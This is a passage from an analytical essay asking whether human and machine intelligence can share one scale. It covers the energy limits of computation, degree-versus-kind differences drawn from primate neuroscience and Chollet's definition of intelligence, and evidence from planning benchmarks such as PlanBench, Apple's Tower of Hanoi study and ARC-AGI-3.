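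Cannell says that conventional computers do lose all that energy. Recovering it would require reversible computers, which avoid erasing information by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards. Such machines would probably be larger, slower and much more sensitive to noise. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, offered some support, saying that statistical physicists regard logically reversible computing as a non-starter. But in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near Landauer's limit.

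Cannell eventually accepted that he should write "limits for conventional computation". That concedes the point about physics and keeps the one about engineering.

### Wiring and cooling

Cannell's engineering limit depends heavily on wires, which account for much of the energy chips use. He models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses energy to pass the bit to the next. Steven Byrnes rejects this model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. On a short wire, the voltage rises along the whole length at once, so no tile copies a bit from its neighbour.

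Byrnes attributes the energy lost in a chip's wires to high voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because the energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, their wires lose up to about a million times more energy than necessary. Engineers could avoid this with microscopic voltage converters or with switches that work at very low voltages. Laboratories have demonstrated some of these devices, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

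This objection weakens Cannell's reply more than the argument over reversible computers does. Wires could lose far less energy even in a computer that erases bits in the ordinary way, so his limit for wiring applies to chips whose wires run at the voltage transistors need, not to conventional computing in general.

The cooling argument concerns the brain's size. Cannell calculates that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it lost heat only by radiation. Critics replied that radiation is the wrong model because blood cools brains and other coolants cool chips. One also argued that a smaller brain would have shorter wires and lose heat more easily through its thinner tissue. Cannell answered that he had meant the temperature only as an illustration, and that shrinking a brain wouldn't reduce the energy its synapses need.

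A colder coolant would remove heat faster but save little energy. At a tenth of the temperature, the Landauer limit is a tenth as high, but pumping the heat back up to the original temperature takes nine times that much energy, so the total is unchanged. A data centre can spread its chips over more space, whoever is right about small brains.

Estimates for real chips suggest moderate room for improvement. Ho and colleagues added up the energy for switching transistors and charging wires. Their median estimate was that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100 before improvement stopped, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Cannell had earlier estimated that graphics chips could become 10 to 100 times as efficient before reaching their practical limits, and the upper end of that range is close to Ho and colleagues' median. At the recent rate of roughly 40 percent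 a year given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a 200-fold improvement would take about 16 years. Chips would then perform about six times as many operations per joule as the brain if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, but fewer if it performs 10¹⁷.

Yudkowsky is therefore right that physics permits far more efficient computation than the brain's, and Cannell is right that nobody knows how to achieve most of that gain. Neither point limits how capable a machine can be. As commenters on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected, an AI system can use the output of a power station, whereas a brain is limited to the energy its owner gets from food. Ho and colleagues calculated that, at their median efficiency limit, a year of the world's energy would power about 10³⁵ FLOP, billions of times GPT-4's training compute.

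### What the energy costs

Byrnes made the economic version of this reply to Cannell. A computer that needed 1,000 times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, or a little more with cooling, which is well below the minimum wage where Byrnes lives.

The hardware costs much more than the electricity. With Epoch AI's allowances for other equipment and cooling, 20 kilowatts would run about 12 H100 chips at full power. They rent for $1.90 to $2.20 an hour each, including electricity, so the total is about $24 an hour. Electricity was also a small part of the cost of training Grok 4. At the 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI assumed, it came to $25 million to $62 million, or 5 to 13 percent of the total.

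Data centres fit the same pattern. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the building and its equipment last five years, all running costs, including electricity, make up about a tenth of the total. In Cannell's formula, then, money usually sets the limit before energy does. Where power stations or grid connections are scarce, energy could set the limit first, whatever the price of electricity.

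Ability per dollar rises much faster than operations per joule. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

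More efficient chips can explain only a small part of this. Even if electricity were the whole cost, a 40 percent improvement in efficiency would cut it by a factor of 1.4 a year, leaving a factor of about 9 for other causes. The main cause is probably smaller models that give equally good answers, since Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score is falling about six times as fast as the price of computation. Prices may also fall because of competition or because investors cover a company's losses, as one reader of the article objected.

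The rate at which costs fall varies with the test and over time. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on maths. The cost of matching a newly reached score at first fell at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later at only 4.7-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another study in which the cost of solving maths problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another, so even within mathematics a dollar doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of ability.

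By Roodman and Bye's calculation, that fall in price would have raised a measure combining ability with cost 725-fold in 18 months, even though the newer model scored the same 75 percent on GPQA Diamond as the older one.

Energy use should be reported alongside the ability score as a separate figure, in watt-hours per completed task, with a note of whether it includes training and cooling. If a company moves a model to chips that use half the electricity and changes nothing else, the model gives the same answers after the same number of operations. Its ability is unchanged, but its ability per joule has doubled. The importance of energy use depends on the application. It matters little to a law firm that pays $2 an hour for electricity, but a robot with a 200 watt-hour battery can run a 20-watt computer for ten hours and a 20-kilowatt one for only 36 seconds.

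## Whether human and machine intelligence differ in degree or in kind

A single scale for brains and machines assumes that they differ only in how much intelligence they have. If people have an ability that machines lack altogether, no position on the scale would represent it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* divides differences between species into quantitative ones, such as greater self-control, and qualitative ones, such as the understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. But a brain may lack an ability only because it is too small, in which case a larger brain of the same kind would have it.

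### A test for degree and kind

On a measure based on compute, two systems differ in degree if the weaker one could match the other by using the same method with some finite multiple of its compute. They differ in kind if the weaker one's performance would level off below the other's, however much compute it was given.

Suppose a model's score follows a curve like a scaling law:

score = ceiling − B / C^β

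If the ceiling is 90, β is 0.1 and the model currently scores 80, halving the shortfall of 10 points takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much compute. A person who scores 85 therefore differs from the model in degree. So does a person who scores 89, although the model would need ten billion times its current compute to match that score. A person who scores 92 differs from the model in kind, because no amount of compute would raise its score above 90.

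This conclusion applies only to one training method. If a new method raised the ceiling to 95, the gap to 92 would become a difference in degree. The right idea can therefore make a difference in kind easy to remove, even though a difference in degree can be impossible to remove in practice.

Since nobody can run an experiment with unlimited compute, the test often gives no clear answer. Here are two invented curves, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 90:

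| Compute | 100 − 60 / C^0.1 | 90 − 50 / C^0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| 100 | 62.1 | 61.9 |
| 1,000 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

The two curves stay within about a point of each other over a thousandfold range of compute, a gap smaller than the noise in many benchmarks. But the first curve reaches 95 at about 60 billion times the starting compute, while the second never reaches it.

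We can't even begin the experiment with brains, because nobody can grow a chimpanzee with three times the neurons. The nearest substitute is to compare primate species, whose brains evolved to many different sizes.

### The human brain as a larger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reviews comparisons of brains across species in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Her team turned the brains of more than 30 species into suspensions of loose cell nuclei and counted the nuclei. A tenfold increase in neurons comes with a brain about 35 times as large in rodents but only 10 or 11 times as large in primates, so large primate brains hold far more neurons than rodent brains of the same size would.

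Under the scaling rule for rodents, a 1.5-kilogram brain would have 12 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, as the rule for primates predicts. Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have 28 billion neurons and gorillas 33 billion. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, and that the number of neurons alone might account for human intelligence.

These figures are imprecise. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts the plausible range for humans at 61 to 99 billion neurons, or 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate. Herculano-Houzel had also predicted that humans have the most neurons of any animal, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human total.

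All but a few billion of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, where it may need them to sense and control its movements. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the elephant only 5.6 billion cortical neurons, while humans have about 18 billion, a fifth of their total. Humans therefore have more cortical neurons than elephants but, by Cannell's figures, fewer than long-finned pilot whales.

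Cell counts also can't show whether human neurons have new kinds of connections, but they do show that much of the difference between humans and other apes could be a matter of size. A threefold difference in size is small by the standards of AI, however. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, tripling compute lowers a language model's loss by only about 5 percent. If scale is the main difference between humans and chimpanzees, something must have greatly amplified its effects.

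### How a small difference could grow

One candidate is a threshold in memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans differ from other primates in how much information their brains can store and pass between their parts in a given time. They cite big differences even on simple tasks, such as picking the odd one out of three wooden objects to get a reward. Children aged six reached 90 percent accuracy after 96 trials on average and children aged three to five after 203, while chimpanzees needed 2,208 and monkeys 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. An instinct for language or social life would hardly help with this task, so the gap looks like a general difference in learning.

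Capacity might matter so much because a learner must hold enough of a sequence to notice a pattern in it. A learner who can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB sees ABA and cannot notice that AB repeats. Cantlon and Piantadosi used a computer model to compare sequences with the shortest programs that generate them. For short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise it. Shorter programs, which amount to rules, appeared once the learner could hold more than four or five items. Analogies have a similar minimum, since "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms. In tests of memory for sequences of locations, baboons did consistently better than chance only with three or four items, while humans did so with up to six.

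Computer science has a comparable result, in which a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in what a machine can do at all. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log n) with the length n of its input, the computer can recognise only patterns that need a fixed number of memory states. It can't check, for example, whether a string of a's is followed by equally many b's, which it could do with enough extra memory.

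Cantlon and Piantadosi also describe a child and a bonobo, both about two years old, who had learned to use the same keyboard of symbols. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, but he had trouble with requests that named two objects, such as peas and sweet potatoes.

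More experience didn't lengthen the bonobo's utterances, so if we hold his brain fixed, the difference looks like one of kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect a bonobo with greater capacity to do better, which would make the difference one of degree. The answer depends on whether we scale up the brain or its training, and a total in FLOP doesn't separate these because it multiplies the two.

The theory's weak point is measurement. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly and that measurements of it vary with the task. If we infer an animal's capacity from how slowly it learns, we can't then use that capacity to explain the slow learning.

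Culture could amplify a small difference further. Cannell thinks that scale and language together took humans across a threshold, after which each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned. A simple model shows how such a threshold works:

knowledge of the next generation = share passed on × present knowledge + new discoveries

Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge. If it passes on half of what it knows, knowledge levels off at 2 units. If it passes on 90 percent, the limit is 10 units, and at 99 percent it is 100. If it passes on everything, knowledge grows without limit. A modest improvement in memory or communication could therefore greatly increase knowledge over many generations, without any new mechanism in the individual brain.

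Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy have defended a strong version of this view, arguing that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) quote this claim in *Darwin's mistake* and reject it.

### Reasoning about relations

Penn and colleagues argue that only humans can reason about relations between relations. Even young children see that a bird goes with its nest in the same way that a dog goes with its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

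In a standard test of this ability, an animal sees a sample such as AA and has to choose BB over CD, because the items in BB are also identical. If the sample is EF, the right choice is GH, not JJ. Several species have learned to do this. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without grasping any relation, by estimating how varied each display is and picking the one closest to the sample.

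Entropy, a measure from information theory, quantifies variety. A display of 16 different icons has an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and a pair of different icons has 1 bit. A display of identical icons has 0 bits, whatever its size. An animal that relies on variety should therefore have more trouble telling "different" from "same" when the displays are small.

Joël Fagot and colleagues had run nearly the same experiment in 2001, with two baboons and two people. All four learned the task with 16 icons. When the sample shrank to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons matched but fell to chance when they differed, as one would expect if they were judging how varied the icons were.

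This is clever evidence about how baboons pass the test, but it comes from only two animals. Jennifer Vonk found that three orangutans and a gorilla could match pairs without any training in symbols. Penn and colleagues answer that an ape could judge variety in pairs too. That may be true, but it means success on this task could never count against their view.

Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that children under about four, like other apes, tend to fail tasks that depend on recognizing a relation unless they have a word for it, such as "same". Chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" also do better, and crows and their relatives pass simple versions. If people acquire the ability gradually as their memory grows, a difference in capacity could also explain why other apes rarely show it. But a separate mechanism that matures in early childhood would produce much the same results.

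In a commentary on Penn and colleagues' *Darwin's mistake*, Gentner and Christie (2008) agree that relational ability is central to human intelligence but give language equal importance. They argue that each strengthens the other, so a small initial advantage could grow into a large one. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thinks Penn and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss animals' abilities.

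Penn and colleagues themselves say minds differ in the *degree* to which they approximate a symbol system, which keeps roles separate from whatever fills them. Such a system represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" with the same parts in different roles. Under the compute test, this would be a difference in kind only if a larger baboon brain of the same design never learned to separate roles from what fills them, and nobody knows whether such a brain would learn to do so.

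### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has a different objection to measuring intelligence by performance. A chess program can beat every human because its programmers built in knowledge of chess or because it played millions of practice games. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that neither makes it intelligent. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. In simplified form:

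intelligence ≈ skill gained × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems start with the same negligible knowledge of a game and reach the same standard, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but the first learned 1,000 times as efficiently.

By this definition, more compute can raise a model's skill without raising its intelligence, because training on 100 times as much text also puts 100 times as much experience in the denominator. But if larger models need fewer examples to learn something new, compute does raise intelligence in Chollet's sense. He says general intelligence is a spectrum, not something a system either has or lacks. His definition therefore supports measuring a different quantity, but it doesn't settle whether people and machines differ in kind.

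People learn from far fewer words than large language models do. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 220 million words, and GPT-3's training text was roughly a thousand times as long. But people also learn from sight and touch, and evolution gives them a head start, so the difference in learning efficiency could be a good deal smaller than the difference in word counts.

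Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test learning efficiency directly. Each shows a few examples of a coloured grid changing according to an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and shape. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this compares how little data solvers need instead of their best performance. It also warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. Someone who learns slowly but remembers and combines ideas unusually well would be a problem for Chollet's definition.

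### A mechanism that a system has or lacks

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay by Thane Ruthenis, defends the strongest version of the view that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. It treats general intelligence as a single mechanism and compares it to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer carry out any possible computation given enough memory. A machine that falls slightly short of Turing completeness can't make up for it with more speed.

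Ruthenis's essay describes general intelligence as the ability to build a model of any situation and plan with it straight away. For example, someone who had forgotten noughts and crosses could read the rules, think for an hour and then reliably beat an opponent who moves at random, without any practice games. Ruthenis thinks animals can't do anything like this because they learn what to do with a new thing only by interacting with it.

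One commenter replies that Turing completeness is very easy to achieve, even for tiny systems. General-purpose computers achieved it decades ago, and programmers have long combined them with planning algorithms. Most progress since then has come from adding better knowledge and strategies. The commenter thinks human progress worked the same way, with language and culture supplying the knowledge, so no further mechanism is needed. This is the simpler explanation, but it leaves open why only humans developed full language.

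The essay also argues from people's apparent ability to understand anything, but Chollet's examples suggest that this ability has limits. People find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. They handle puzzles about flat shapes well and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness: fit people do well at many sports, but nobody's body is suited to the surface of Venus. The essay answers that such limits are quantitative and that pen and paper can overcome many of them. By the same standard, we should let a machine keep notes and run programs before deciding that it lacks the mechanism.

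One of Ruthenis's later examples poses a difficulty for the compute test. In a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), Ruthenis imagines a flowchart that lists what an intelligent agent would do after every possible series of observations. With ten possible observations at each step, a flowchart for 100 steps would need 10¹⁰⁰ branches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Because that number is finite, the flowchart and the agent differ in degree under the compute test, but Ruthenis considers them different in kind because the flowchart's internal structure is wrong.

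For forecasting, the size of the compute multiple matters more than whether the difference is called one of degree or kind. Ruthenis expects language models to approximate general intelligence much more efficiently than a flowchart would, but thought in 2025 that compute would probably run out before the approximation became good enough to transform the world.

### New theorems and new jobs

We can now check another of the 2023 essay's claims, that a system without general intelligence would not contribute original results to research. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI's help, followed in November.

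If these models have the mechanism, developers produced it without knowing what it was. There could still be a sharp threshold, but it would be much harder to use as an argument that present methods can't reach it. If the models lack the mechanism, then original mathematics doesn't require it, which is a serious problem for the essay because it had treated new ideas as the mark of general intelligence.

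By Chollet's definition, proving these theorems demonstrates less intelligence, because the models needed so much experience to become good at mathematics. Computers can check many proofs automatically, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems. Most jobs offer far fewer chances to practise, and feedback may take months.

Models can learn from very little information within a single task. A model told that the invented word "vulpnftj" stands for −1 can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2. The 2023 essay describes this as filling in a blank in a procedure the model already has. It acknowledges that the same explanation could cover almost any new game, because nobody can tell how close the game is to others in the training data.

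The clearer gap is in lasting learning. An employee can still apply a correction months after receiving it. A language model can use the correction while it stays in the text the model is working from, but the model's parameters normally don't change. In another comment on Zvi's post, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the lack of continual learning clearly kept models short of artificial general intelligence. He thought closing the gap probably wouldn't require more scale, but said nobody knew how hard it would be.

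If Nesov is right, this is a difference in kind that a better method could remove without more compute. His comment dates from September 2025, and there is little direct evidence about later models. The models that Epoch AI tried on its staff's tasks all fell short, but possibly for reasons other than an inability to learn on the job.

### People and models on four dimensions

A version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from September 2026 puts people and models on the same scales, with four dimensions instead of one. A single dimension couldn't represent both groups, because most people score close to 100 percent on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The single-dimension version fitted for comparison leaves out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

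The new version predicts a score as follows:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The four θ values are the abilities of the person or model, and the a values measure how much the benchmark depends on each. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and g is the score from guessing, such as 25 percent with four options. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can compensate for weakness in another.

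The developers included nine tiers of people in the table alongside the models. The tiers range from the average person through skilled generalists and domain experts to top performers and committees of experts, and include two tiers of high-school students. But only 6 percent of the table's cells contain scores, about six for each tier or model. Without further assumptions, repeated runs converged on two different sets of dimensions.

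The developers therefore added two assumptions. First, wherever the order of human tiers was obvious, higher tiers had to be at least as good as lower ones on every dimension. For example, experts had to match or beat skilled generalists, and a committee had to match or beat its members. Second, they assumed that each model improved somewhat on its predecessor, though the data could outweigh this assumption. The ten runs still disagreed under the first assumption alone, but with both, they all produced the same four dimensions. When fitted with three dimensions instead, they disagreed again. The four-dimensional fit also predicted held-out scores far better than a one-dimensional fit.

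Six of the ten runs gave these results:

| Dimension | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Above the average person, below domain experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human tier |
| Long practical tasks | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
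| Older question-answering tests | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unknown, since no leading model has taken them |

The best models have a large lead over human experts on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, experts in the relevant field scored 81 percent and the best model scored 95 percent. Highly educated people from other fields scored 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing. On a set of questions about hazardous chemistry, experts scored 43 percent and the best model scored 81 percent. The developers caution that these benchmarks reward broad recall more than the ability to do research.

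The experts' lead on puzzles is much less certain, because the data contain no expert scores for ARC-AGI or ARC-AGI-2. The average person scored 77 percent on ARC-AGI and 60 percent on ARC-AGI-2, and science and engineering graduates scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI. The developers required the fit to rank experts at least as high as the graduates, which may be a reasonable assumption.

The other four runs fit the scores equally well but placed people considerably lower on long practical tasks and somewhat higher on puzzles. According to these runs, models will soon pass every human tier on practical tasks but still trail the average person on puzzles. The data are too sparse to show which version is right.

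Models are improving on all three dimensions where there is enough evidence to judge, as one would expect if human and machine intelligence differ in degree. But this improvement was measured over a period when AI companies were changing their methods as well as adding compute, so it can't show what more compute alone would do.

### When one system is more intelligent overall

Some critics infer from such uneven profiles that it makes no sense to call a machine more intelligent than a person. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* answers with a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, though a cargo ship obviously is. The parody's reasoning is that largeness might mean height, weight or volume, and no single measure is generally accepted.

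The joke works because the ship is longer, heavier and more voluminous. The comparison is less clear for a giraffe and a hippopotamus, since the giraffe is taller and the hippopotamus usually heavier. We can rank two things overall without deciding how much each dimension counts only if one is at least as large on every dimension and larger on at least one. The same rule applies to abilities. It needs only an ordinal scale on each dimension and gives only an order, so we can't use it to measure *how much* more intelligent one system is than another.

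If abilities were unrelated, one system would rarely beat another on all of them. With four independent abilities, one of two randomly chosen systems would lead on all four one time in eight, and with ten abilities, one time in 512. Such complete leads are more common when abilities rise together or when the overall gap is large, which is why we can safely rank GPT-5 above GPT-2.

Even humans and chimpanzees may not pass this test. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a review of brain differences among mammals, rejects the idea that large-brained primates are uniformly more intelligent. The post with the parody grants that chimpanzees may be better at some specific things, but argues that humans can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, while chimpanzees survive because people let them. That is a good reason to take powerful AI seriously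 even if it has weaknesses. But this argument ranks species by power, which depends on culture and population size as well as individual minds.

Under the post's definition, a system is artificial general intelligence once people can no longer find ways in which it is less capable than they are. A reader of the post doubts that AI will ever have such a complete lead over people. The reader expects AI systems, however skilled, to keep doing some things badly and to learn to avoid those things, as people avoid relying on their poor night vision by turning on a light.

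In most runs of the September index, the best models outscore the average person on all three dimensions with enough evidence. They score higher than domain experts on science but lower on puzzles, so they don't yet lead experts overall. In the same runs, models match experts on puzzles by spring 2027 if recent trends continue. But the index doesn't measure learning on the job, so a model could lead on every dimension and still be less useful after a year than an employee who kept improving.

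## Whether more compute closes gaps in planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by their expected results. A chess player who gives up a knight to win a queen three moves later is planning, and so is a cook who starts the potatoes before the fish. Critics of current AI often say that more compute won't give it the ability to plan. Planning is also one of the few abilities for which we can estimate how much extra compute should help.

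### What compute buys a planner

A planner can use compute to search through possible sequences of actions before choosing one. With b options at each step, there are b^d plans of d steps, so looking one step further ahead takes b times as much compute. If b is 10, a million times as much compute lets the planner look six steps further. In chess, where a typical position allows about 35 moves, the same increase adds fewer than four steps. A trained network can in effect make b smaller by skipping unpromising moves, as the networks in Jones's Hex agents did. If it cuts 35 options to 3, the million-fold increase adds about 12 steps.

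Intermediate goals can save far more. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options each, which makes 10²⁰ possible plans. A planner that first splits the task into four stages of five steps has to search only 4 × 10⁵ short plans. This method, called hierarchical planning, is equivalent here to a 2.5 × 10¹⁴-fold increase in compute. For a plan of 40 steps in eight stages, it is equivalent to an increase of more than 10³⁴-fold. The compute-equivalent gain grows with the length of the plan, so it has no fixed value. The difficulty is choosing stages that lead to the goal.

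Compute can also make each step more reliable. If each step succeeds with probability p and a single failure ruins the plan, a plan of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Success rate per step | Plan length with even odds of success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes it feasible to carry out plans ten times as long. METR therefore suggests that evaluators could count the "nines" of reliability, so that going from 99 to 99.9 percent counts as the same gain as going from 90 to 99 percent.

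The compute needed to add a nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, depends on how fast errors fall with compute (C). One more nine takes 100 times the compute if the error rate falls as C^−0.5, and ten billion times if it falls as C^−0.1. The earlier estimate was that ten times the training compute makes a model's time horizon about four times as long. If longer tasks simply have more steps, that would correspond to an exponent of about −0.6, and one more nine would take about 46 times the compute.

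Extra inference can make longer plans feasible with much less compute. Suppose a model that gets 99 percent of steps right tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. It goes wrong only if at least two attempts fail, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time. With three times the compute per step, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing a plan of about 2,300 steps, 34 times as long as before. But this works only if the errors are independent. A model that has misunderstood a rule will make the same mistake all three times.

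### Stacking blocks

PlanBench, which researchers at Arizona State University developed in 2022, tests whether a model can work out how to turn one arrangement of blocks into another by moving one block at a time. Most of the early problems had at most five blocks and could be solved in eight steps or fewer. Even so, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM did poorly, and *PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 also fell short on most types of task.

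The researchers also disguised the problems by replacing the ordinary words with unrelated ones, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The logic stayed the same. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, give these success rates on 600 problems of each kind, without a worked example:

| System | Plain words | Disguised words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
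| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward | 100% | 100% |

Fast Downward is a classical planner, a program that searches for plans in any problem with formally stated rules. It took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3, yet it solved only five of the 600 disguised problems. GPT-4 solved only 10 percent even when the researchers gave it the key to the disguise. At least for models that had learned mostly by predicting text, the gap looked like a difference in kind, meaning that no finite multiple of compute would close it with the same method.

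OpenAI's o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, then solved more than half of them. Its gain came from both reinforcement learning, which trained it to reason in writing, and more inference compute. Running it on 100 problems cost $42, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. It also solved 37 percent of problems in a new disguise made of random strings, so it can't simply have memorised the published one.

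On problems with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved only 24 percent, even when they were stated in plain words. A constant error rate per step can't explain this drop. If the short plans averaged eight steps, a 98 percent success rate implies that about 99.7 percent of steps were right, and plans of 30 steps should then have succeeded about 92 percent of the time.

The individual steps must have become harder, which makes sense for a system that searches, because five blocks can stand in 501 arrangements and 20 blocks in more than 10²⁰. But a planner can solve these problems without searching, by taking every stack apart and then building the new stacks from the bottom up, which moves each block at most twice. A model that had learned this rule would only have needed to apply it reliably.

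Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped the number of reasoning tokens o1-preview could use, so more inference compute might have raised its score. It is less clear that more compute would have helped the model recognise unsolvable problems. When they made 100 problems impossible, o1-preview recognised only 27 percent of them and produced a complete but wrong plan for 54 percent.

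### When the answer is too long to write out

In June 2025, Apple researchers made a similar argument about reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

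On every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. The Apple researchers suggested that the models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the failures came from faults in the test. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000, so no model could have written it out. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution, so the models could not pass them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models did well.

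These objections don't cover all the failures. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and the models failed at that size too. But a model that understood the puzzle perfectly and got 99 percent of its moves right would have only about one chance in 30,000 of finishing without a mistake. At 99.9 percent, it would have a 36 percent chance. We would expect small, unrelated slips to produce a sudden collapse in accuracy, so the collapse doesn't show that the models lacked the ability to plan.

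The river-crossing results are better evidence for Apple's view. One model made up to 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than about five in a solvable river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Its error rate depended on the puzzle, perhaps because the Tower of Hanoi is far more common in training text. So the gap on the Tower of Hanoi was a matter of degree, and an outside tool as simple as a program could close it. The experiment can't show whether more compute would have helped with river crossing.

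Later in 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared three newer models with LAMA, a strong classical planner, in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They asked the models to write out plans directly for problems from an international planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many problems as LAMA. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered all three models' scores, but much less than it had in the past.

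Within about a year of o1-preview's release, GPT-5 had matched a specialised planner on ordinary problems without using one. New training and more reasoning at inference both contributed, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-5 to separate their effects. Some of the gap remained on disguised problems, but it had shrunk so quickly that the early near-zero scores aren't good evidence of a permanent barrier.

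### Games without instructions

In all these tests, the model knows the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3, which François Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, withholds both. The player sees a coloured grid, tries actions, and has to discover how the game works and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

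The scores measure efficiency as well as success. For each level that a model completes,

score = (human actions / model actions)²

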